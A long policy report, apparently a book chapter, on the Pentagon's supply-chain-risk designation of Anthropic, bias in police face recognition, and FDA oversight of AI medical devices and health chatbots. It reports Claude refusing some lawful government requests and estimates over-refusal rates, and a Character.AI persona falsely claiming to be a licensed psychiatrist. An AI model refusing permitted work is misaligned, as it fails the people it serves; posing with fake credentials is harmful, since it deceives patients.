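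Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. The majority therefore did not disagree with Lin's reading of Section 3252, where the word "adversary" suggests bad intent.

The judges also relied on Claude's record. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later fixed these problems. It adds that the government had dropped its claim about interference with installed models, but the court found it enough that Anthropic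 trains Claude and could supply updated versions.

Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new model before installing it. But testing can miss rare refusals. A model that wrongly refused one request in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of refusing none of 1,000 test requests. In a war with millions of requests, it would wrongly refuse hundreds. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to worry about relying on Claude, but nearly as good a reason to worry about OpenAI's or Google's models, which are also trained to refuse some requests.

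The main difficulty with Katsas's reading is that if training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, nearly every commercial AI model meets that part of the definition. A company with effective safeguards would fit it better than one that announced safeguards but didn't implement them. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but in practice the law would do little to stop him from excluding a developer whose limits he disliked while keeping another with similar ones.

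Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to PJ Media, she argued that the majority had stretched "manipulate" further than Congress intended. Courts often assume that a general word following a list of specific ones covers things of the same kind. This rule supports her, because most people would not group a publicly stated safety limit with sabotage. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. Katsas's best reply is that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

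The two courts are harder to reconcile on the government's motives. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found that it had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The courts were judging different measures, and those before Lin included two angry social media posts and a ban that reached far beyond defence. But the government took all the measures within a week, and Michael supplied much of the justification in both cases.

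### The state of the case

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the Pentagon owed it notice and a chance to respond before the decision. The three-judge panel had ruled that prompt notice afterwards was enough.

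The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). This is hard to accept, since hundreds of companies sell the government software with restrictions. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, full-court rehearings are rare, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November, with no decision on the petition.

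In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Other agencies can use it, and so can contractors in their other business.

### The case for each side

The government's supporters argue that voters choose a president, who appoints the people in charge of the military, and that nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, agreed in the institute's statement on Lin's ruling that national security must not end judicial review and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thought that a company could not embed its product in military systems and still keep a "private veto over lawful operations".

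Suppose a ship's crew has 90 seconds to respond to 30 incoming missiles, and the software that assigns a target to each interceptor runs on Claude. Nobody would want to spend that time deciding whether "lethal autonomous warfare" covers shooting down a missile with no one on board, or asking Anthropic. A sensible contract could settle this case in advance, but not every case. The captain also may not know that a subcontractor built Claude into the software.

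Anthropic's supporters can answer that its limits on Claude don't bind the military, since the Pentagon could have turned to another company's model the next day to build autonomous weapons. Suppliers in other fields also refuse some uses of their products. Pfizer, for example, restricts sales of its drugs to keep them out of executions, and American states still decide whether to have a death penalty. Supporters can also argue that a developer knows things about its product that a general doesn't, and that it would be strange for the law to punish the company for admitting that the product isn't good enough.

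According to MeriTalk, seventeen former national security officials also argued in a brief for Anthropic that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They said the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before supplying its reasons. Many of the signatories MeriTalk names served under Democratic presidents, but some of the group worked for Republican administrations.

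Which side is right depends partly on how easily the Pentagon can replace an AI supplier. If there are five similar models, one company's refusal has little effect on the military, and elected officials still make the decisions. If one model is far ahead of the rest, its developer's terms start to work like national policy, and the complaint about unelected executives becomes much stronger. In early 2026, the Pentagon had several alternatives, so it had a good case for changing suppliers but a poor one for stopping a company that makes army boots from using Claude.

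### What the refusal changed

Anthropic kept its promise when its customer rejected it, a test most voluntary commitments have not faced. The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told Lin that the government's full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to another model.

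Lin's order of 26 March limited the damage to Anthropic, which also had many customers outside government. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company's shares ended their first day of public trading in November at $97.17, up from an offer price of $83. A start-up that earned most of its money from defence contractors would probably have had to give in.

It is much less clear that the refusal protected anyone. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If that is true, the exclusions would not have prevented any deaths or spying in the near term. If it is false, the Pentagon can use a rival's model instead, and the refusal could make matters worse if that model is less accurate. Suppose Claude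 would misidentify two targets in every 100 and its replacement three. Over 1,000 attacks, Anthropic's decision would lead to ten more mistakes, though Anthropic could fairly reply that it never agreed to the 20 that Claude would have made.

Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The two exclusions did not cover that kind of support. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities", and complained that Anthropic prohibits weapons development and battlefield management. RedState, which is not hostile to the Pentagon, reports that Anthropic does permit weapons development, so Michael may have described the company's restrictions more broadly than the courts did.

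The best evidence that Anthropic's refusal helped is indirect. OpenAI added its stronger wording on surveillance days after the dispute became national news, and it would probably have faced less pressure to do so if Anthropic had quietly signed. The public also learned what the Pentagon was asking for, which is usually confidential. But the other suppliers accepted "all lawful uses" or something close to it, and their remaining limits depend heavily on how the government interprets the law.

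The exclusions could constrain the Pentagon only if every capable supplier insisted on them. Suppliers that agreed to do so might face an antitrust case, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the government a way to punish any company that refuses to drop them. Congress could instead limit autonomous weapons or the purchase of Americans' data by law. "All lawful uses" would then exclude whatever uses the law prohibited in every company's contract.

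## Police face recognition and the promises on bias

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling face recognition to police. Most police departments already used other suppliers, and the rest could switch to them, just as the Pentagon could later replace Anthropic with a rival. Face recognition is still a good test of promises about bias. Outsiders have measured how error rates differ between demographic groups in many products, so they can check whether a developer narrowed the gap. It is harder to find out whether police then arrested fewer innocent people.

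### How a face search works

A detective usually starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. It compares this template with that of every photograph in a database, often of mugshots or driving licence photos, and gives each pair a similarity score. The score is not a probability, so 90 out of 100 does not mean a 90% chance that both pictures show the same person.

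The software can return either only the photographs that score above a threshold or a ranked list of fixed length, however low the scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests these products, explains the difference in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Police have traditionally used the ranked list. If the offender is in the database and the picture is good, he will usually be on the list. If he isn't in the database, the software still lists, say, eight people, all of them innocent of this crime.

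Police can also lower the threshold when a search finds nobody. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives an example using software from Clearview AI, which searches photographs it has copied from the internet. A threshold of 45 produces no candidates, but lowering it to 42 produces two, so the detective now has two people to investigate from the same picture.

### One threshold, two error rates

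Suppose the software compares ten pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different people from one group. Nine pairs score below 2 and one scores 3.1. It then compares ten such pairs from a second group, whose faces it distinguishes less well. Six score below 2, and the others score 2.6, 2.9, 3.2 and 3.4. With a threshold of 3, the false-match rate is 10% in the first group and 20% in the second. A threshold of 3.5 would remove every false match, but the software would miss an offender whose old licence photograph scores 3.3.

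A separate threshold for each group would help only if the unknown person's group were known, and it usually isn't. NIST recommends setting one threshold strict enough for the group with the most false positives.

A large database multiplies the errors. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and N is the number of people in the database, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

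If the false match rate is one in 100,000 per comparison, a search of 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of producing a false match. The chance rises to 63% with 100,000 people, and a search of a million would produce about ten false matches on average.

When groups have different error rates, the make-up of the database also affects the number of false matches. The formula from NIST (2022) multiplies each group's false-match rate by its number of people in the database and adds the results. In one of NIST's examples, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false-match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, they should expect about 200 false matches for the women and eight for the men, although women make up only a fifth of the database. The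 formula assumes that the software compares each pair of faces independently. Some products don't, so testers have to measure their errors directly.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) demonstrated the effect in 2018 with Amazon's Rekognition. It compared the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots at the default threshold of 80%, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Only about one comparison in 480,000 produced a false match, but this affected one member in 19. People of colour were about 20% of Congress and 39% of the false matches, though 28 cases are too few to measure the gap precisely. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 99%. An early police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo that it used no threshold.

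### The Gender Shades audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of bias in face software, tested products that classify faces as male or female, not face searches. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified the members' skin types. In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Overall error rates were between 6% and 12%, but the rates for women with darker skin were much higher.

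The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names two months later. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
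| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 0.3% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

There is good evidence that the audit prompted the improvements. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies took about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The updates improved accuracy most for the group with the worst results, without reducing it for anyone else.

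The comparison with Amazon and Kairos adds less, because nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017. Amazon's 31% error rate for darker-skinned women might have been down from 50% that year, or it might have been unchanged. The researchers also chose the two companies deliberately, Amazon because it was promoting its product to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The figures fit the view that naming a company makes it act, but they can't show how much the named companies would have improved anyway.

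A company can also make an error rate look better by choosing which answers to count. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Buolamwini and Raji counted every answer and found an error rate of 17%.

More accurate gender classification does not prove that face search has improved. In December 2019, NIST reported that error rates varied by demographic group for most of the face recognition algorithms it had tested. In one-to-one comparisons, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

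### What NIST measures now

NIST last updated its explanation of these group tests in December 2025. The test database holds border photographs of about 350,000 people, in eight groups defined by sex and region of birth. NIST searches it with good-quality visa-style photographs. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that two in every 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database produce a false match.

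In one result NIST highlights, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, or in roughly 400 of every 1,000 searches. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high as for Eastern European women, or 38 in 1,000. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The gap between groups can therefore vary greatly depending on which algorithm a buyer chooses.

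Part of the gap comes from the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to return a false match. Adjusting for this reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold per comparison. But the database holds only 10,675 West African women, so the same adjustment raises their gap from 19-fold to about 50-fold.

NIST finds that false matches are generally more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young, with some exceptions. One algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. These differences probably arise because training data include too few people from some groups and developers did not train their software to equalise the rates.

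These figures do not measure the gap between Black and white people in an American city. NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and chose countries with little recent migration between continents. Its photographs were also much better than most security footage. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's. Poor pictures may widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the algorithm.

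Suppliers argue that the errors are small. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an example from the 2019 tests in which false-match rates were 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. Those rates are low for unlocking a phone, but in a database of 10,000 people from each group, a search would produce about ten false matches for a Black woman and two or three for a Black man. The association argues more convincingly that customers are less likely to buy the worst algorithms, but NIST finds that the leading algorithms' error rates also generally differ between demographic groups.

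NIST measures the error rates of face recognition software, but it doesn't set a maximum, certify products or stop their sale. A legislature can attach duties to NIST's results, as Virginia did in 2022. Police there may use only software that correctly matches at least 98% of faces in a relevant NIST test and shows "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. The 98% threshold covers missed matches, but false matches, which can lead to a wrongful arrest, come under the vaguer requirement of "minimal" variations.

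### The promises of June 2020

The three companies made their announcements during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June, IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. It also opposed the use of any company's face recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition's face technology. On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed the technology.

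IBM withdrew only its "general-purpose" face recognition product. In 2023, The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the platform was not general-purpose and would not support mass surveillance. That is a fair reading of its 2020 letter, though many people who praised the company that year probably thought it had left the face recognition business.

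Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. The pause covers police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. In January 2024, FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon said that this did not break the pause. The department described the project as finding content such as weapons and nudity in images, which Rekognition can do without identifying anyone.

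Microsoft went further in some respects. In 2022 it began requiring customers to get approval to identify faces, and it withdrew features that guessed a person's gender, age or emotions. In 2024 it barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Its original promise mentioned only police departments, so it was unclear whether a federal agency such as the FBI could still buy the technology. Congress has not passed the national law that Microsoft was waiting for.

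On a narrow reading, all three companies seem to have kept their promises, and the promises were clear enough for journalists to check. But police and the public had no right to enforce them, and each company could decide what counted as an exception.

The larger problem is that these companies supplied little of the face recognition that American police used. Michigan's state police, for example, had a system from DataWorks Plus with algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. Clearview AI kept selling to police, and its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with it. That is the company's own figure, but it suggests that police easily found another supplier.

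### "An investigative lead only"

Most American police departments that use face recognition have a rule that a match is only a lead, and that an officer must investigate further before arresting anyone. The rule requires a human in the loop, but it has failed people it is meant to protect.

In 2018, a thief took about $3,800 worth of watches from a shop in Detroit. The state police ran a face recognition search on a frame from the security video, which returned an old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man. They sent Detroit police a report on him, marked in capital letters as "not a positive identification". A detective showed a line-up of six photographs, including that one, to a security contractor who had not seen the theft but had watched the same video. She chose Williams. Detroit police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

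At least three people thus had a chance to stop the mistake: a state police analyst, the detective and the contractor. But they were not independent checks. A face search finds the strangers who look most like the person in the picture, so the wrong candidate is often convincing. A witness who then sees that candidate among five less similar faces is likely to pick the same wrong person.

People are also bad at comparing strangers' faces. White and colleagues found in 2015 that passport officers, who did this work professionally, were no better than students at picking the right person from a list of eight candidates, and the students made mistakes on more than half the lists. Grother notes that software is now far better than people at this task, although a careful person can sometimes rule out a match by spotting a small feature on only one of the faces.

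Even a fairly good reviewer can produce many false leads. Suppose police run 100 searches, and the offender is in the database for 60 of them. In those 60, the software always lists him and the reviewer always chooses him. In the other 40, every candidate is innocent, but the reviewer still chooses someone 30% of the time. The police then have 72 leads, and 12 of them, or one in six, point to an innocent person.

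In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, obtained a warrant for Nijeer Parks after a false face recognition match. He spent ten days in jail, although he had been about 30 miles from the crime. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and held her for 11 hours. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. An officer with no technical knowledge could have seen this by comparing the footage with Woodruff.

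The federation counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always tell defendants that they used face recognition. Nobody publishes the total number of searches, so nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest. Most of the people in the known cases are Black. The error-rate gap may be one reason. An algorithm with equal error rates would remove that cause but not two other possible ones: police may search for Black suspects more often, and mugshot databases hold a disproportionate number of Black people.

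### The Detroit settlement

Williams sued Detroit, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and accepted limits on how its police use face recognition:

- Officers may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because a witness chose that person from a line-up that directly followed one.
- They may not hold such a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime.
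- The department must train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- It must review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so Williams's lawyers can go back to the judge if the police break it. Since 2019, Detroit had had a policy that restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions and required a second analyst and a supervisor to approve a match. That policy was in force when officers arrested Woodruff. Unlike the earlier policy, the 2024 agreement lets someone outside the department enforce the rules, and it requires new evidence as well as another look at the same photograph.

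Under the new rules, the contractor's choice could not have justified arresting Williams. The detective would have needed other evidence connecting him to the shop, such as phone records, and would presumably have found none.

The settlement binds only Detroit, not the companies that made the software. It is also too early to measure its effect on wrongful arrests. Detroit had three known cases from 2019 to 2023. At that rate, the city would have about a 30% chance of going two years without another even if the settlement had changed nothing.

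The US Federal Trade Commission can act directly against private companies that use face recognition, but it has no similar power over city police departments. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used the technology to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the commission barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years, after finding more false matches in Black and Asian areas.

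### Two reviewers under European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and its fifth paragraph adds a duty for systems that identify people at a distance. Once this duty applies, nobody using such a system may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

If two reviewers each wrongly accept 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept about 9%. But if the second reviewer knows the first one's answer, or the same resemblance misleads them both, the figure could stay close to 30%. Requiring them to review the match "separately" addresses the first problem. The second is harder to avoid because both reviewers look at the same two faces, so Detroit's requirement for independent evidence is a stronger safeguard.

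The same paragraph exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A national law could therefore let a single police officer confirm a match that leads to an arrest, while a football stadium would always need two reviewers before it turned a fan away. A narrower exception for emergencies would still have allowed flexibility where there is a case for it, such as when police are looking for a kidnapped child and only one trained officer is on duty.

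### A contrast from health care

An error-rate gap can also arise because a developer chose the wrong thing to predict. In a 2019 *Science* paper, Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The algorithm therefore underestimated how sick they were.

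At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer that checked only the accuracy of its cost predictions could honestly have reported no bias.

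The researchers contacted the developer, which press reports identified as Optum. The company repeated their analysis on data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. The researchers then worked unpaid with the company on a version that predicted health as well as cost. In tests, the new version reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, asking it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

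The developer repeated the analysis and helped with a correction although no law required it to, and the case is one of the better examples of voluntary work on bias. That work depended on researchers who had both patients' records and the algorithm's scores, and few outsiders get access to both. The 84% figure came from tests on past data, and the study did not show how many more Black patients received extra care.

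## Health: regulated medical devices and general chatbots

In medicine, unlike in police face recognition, a US regulator can keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it works. MedTech Dive reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. Yet OpenAI claims that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness (Nguyen, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns*). A chatbot can answer many of the same questions as a regulated device without FDA review, mainly because its developer says it is intended for a different purpose.

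### How intended use decides

Under US law, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The FDA infers this intent mainly from the maker's claims, though it may also consider the product's design and how the maker sells it. A company can therefore sell a heart-rate sensor as a fitness tracker without review, but needs authorisation if it advertises that the same sensor detects an irregular heartbeat.

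In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
- It makes or supports recommendations to a health professional.
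- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads brain scans fails the image condition, so it is a device even if a doctor checks every result. Software that reads a doctor's notes and lists possible causes of a headache, with reasons for each, might meet all four conditions. If a company sold the same list to patients as a diagnosis, the exclusion would not apply, because a patient is not a health professional.

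The last condition makes human review a reason to leave software unregulated. This is a little worrying, since doctors in experiments often followed wrong advice that they were free to reject. The FDA partly allows for this tendency, known as automation bias, by considering how automated the software is and how quickly the doctor must decide. Software that advises an emergency doctor who has two minutes to decide would probably fail the condition.

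### An eye test from trial to recall

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Clinic staff, who don't need to know how to read retinal images, photograph the retinas of a patient with diabetes, and the software checks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. It then outputs an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test her again in 12 months.

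The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). It put IDx-DR in Class II through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. It also wrote special rules for later products of the same kind, including requirements for clinical data, user training and a hazard analysis.

The developer tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. Of the 819 whose results it could analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy according to expert graders, and the software detected 87.4% of them. It correctly cleared 89.5% of the other 621. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. But with only 198 patients with the condition, the true detection rate could plausibly have been as low as 82%.

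Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13, and would refer about 95 patients without it. A specialist can correct an unnecessary referral, but a patient the software misses may wait a year for another test. The FDA judged this acceptable for a test that many diabetic patients otherwise skip.

The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, also took out malpractice insurance and said it accepts responsibility for the system's errors. This commitment was voluntary, but it is more useful to an injured patient than most promises of human control.

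A device maker normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes certain changes in advance. For example, a plan might let a developer retrain an eye test for a second brand of camera, as long as the test still detects 85% of cases in a fixed set of test images. Adding a test for glaucoma would fall outside the plan. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

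After a device is sold, its maker must generally report a death or serious injury to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to it. The maker must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but individual doctors generally do not. Makers carry out most recalls themselves, and the FDA can order one if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A software recall may involve only an update.

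This system works best when someone notices the error. If a patient loses her sight two years after the software cleared her, her new doctor may blame the speed of the disease and never look at the old photographs. Incident reports probably miss many failures of this kind.

### Devices cleared without clinical trials

Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route than IDx-DR did. Under the 510(k) procedure, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA may accept laboratory tests or existing patient data as evidence and doesn't usually require a trial with new patients.

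*Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorisations of AI devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 devices had been through a randomised trial. Some makers may have given the FDA data that they did not publish, so the 226 devices were not necessarily untested. But a hospital choosing between two of them would have had little published evidence to compare.

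There is also little public information about bias. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) found that summaries for fewer than a third of 903 devices gave results by sex. For the rest, outsiders cannot check how much error rates differ between men and women, though the gap may be small.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices, about 6%, to 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Differences in risk between kinds of product might explain part of that link. A recall also shows that someone found the fault and had a procedure for dealing with it, which can't be said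 of most errors by a general chatbot.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that large academic hospitals examine AI tools closely, but that it is often unclear who must make sure a tool keeps working. She thinks vendors should do this but says that, in her experience, they do not always do so.

### Why ChatGPT Health is not treated as a device

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and wellness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI says the service supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In November OpenAI extended it to Android phones and desktop computers in the United States. Elbalad News' *ChatGPT Health يصل إلى أندرويد والكمبيوتر.. إليك أبرز المزايا والقيود* (2026) reports that the service can now remind some paying users about preventive care based on their records. OpenAI repeated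 that it is not for clinical use.

Other companies make similar distinctions. When Anthropic let users connect health records to Claude in January 2026, it said Claude would acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to professionals for personal guidance. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives personalised wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA.

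Suppose the woman with the sudden headache stays at home and asks a chatbot what to do. If she has a bleed and the chatbot tells her to rest, the error is as dangerous as missing the bleed on a scan. The developer can answer that its chatbot offers general information, as a medical encyclopaedia does, and that its terms tell her not to treat the answer as a diagnosis. The comparison with an encyclopaedia is weaker once the chatbot has read her records and is discussing her own symptoms. The FDA could argue from this design and the company's publicity about health that the company intends the chatbot to help people diagnose themselves. So far the FDA has not treated the general chatbots as devices, and MedTech Dive describes them as outside the agency's purview.

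Congress was stricter about software that advises patients than about software that advises doctors, yet hundreds of millions of patients use chatbots that the FDA has not reviewed.

States have other powers. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint against Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes it as the first case in which a state medical board accused a chatbot of practising medicine without authorisation. The board alleges that a character named Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that its service carries disclaimers. Disclaimers may help the developer less in this case because the complaint concerns how the chatbot presented itself to users.

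Utah has instead suspended some of its licensing rules for companies that meet stated conditions. In a pilot run by Nolla Health, an AI system scores photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams. Doctors review every prescription at first and may eventually review only 10%. To reduce the reviews, the company must show 95% agreement with doctors and no missed "hard stops", cases where the system must not prescribe. The pilot at least requires evidence before reducing human oversight, though at 95% agreement doctors could still disagree with 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions.

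### The FDA's guidance of January and its questions of August

On 6 January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on decision support and on wellness products, and it reissued the decision-support guidance on 29 January. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual that the agency made such changes without first seeking public comment.

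Under its previous guidance, the FDA treated software that gives a doctor one specific recommendation as a device. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. It takes the same approach to some risk scores. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may escape review, but software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours might not. The new guidance doesn't specify a cutoff between a day and several years.

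The wellness guidance now lets some wearable products estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if their makers avoid medical claims. The FDA had warned the wearables company WHOOP that a blood-pressure estimate was inherently medical. A product may suggest seeing a professional but may not call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that this will confuse people, who will want to know why they should go.

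The law firm Covington (2026) says the decision-support guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. This seems right for general chatbots. Although OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health a day after the January announcement, the guidance concerns software for professionals, and chatbots had been answering patients' questions without FDA review for years.

In a paper published on 18 August, the FDA asked how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices. It proposed judging a function's risk by what the software does (inform, direct or act) and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can direct a user without words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. If a chatbot tells someone that her headache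 sounds like a migraine and usually passes in a day, she may stay at home despite the disclaimer.

The paper also suggests testing generative devices somewhat as medical schools test students. A developer would first run the finished product through benchmarks with pass marks fixed in advance. The developer would then confirm the results in real or realistic use, for example by having the software advise on real cases without anyone acting on its answers. After an update, the developer could repeat the benchmarks and compare the results.

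Many such devices will run on a model from another company, which can change the model without telling the device maker much about it. The FDA has suggested addressing this with a confidential file in which the model's developer would describe the model's training data, known failures, results for different groups and plans for updates. The file would be voluntary, and the device maker would remain responsible for safety even if the developer told the FDA nothing.

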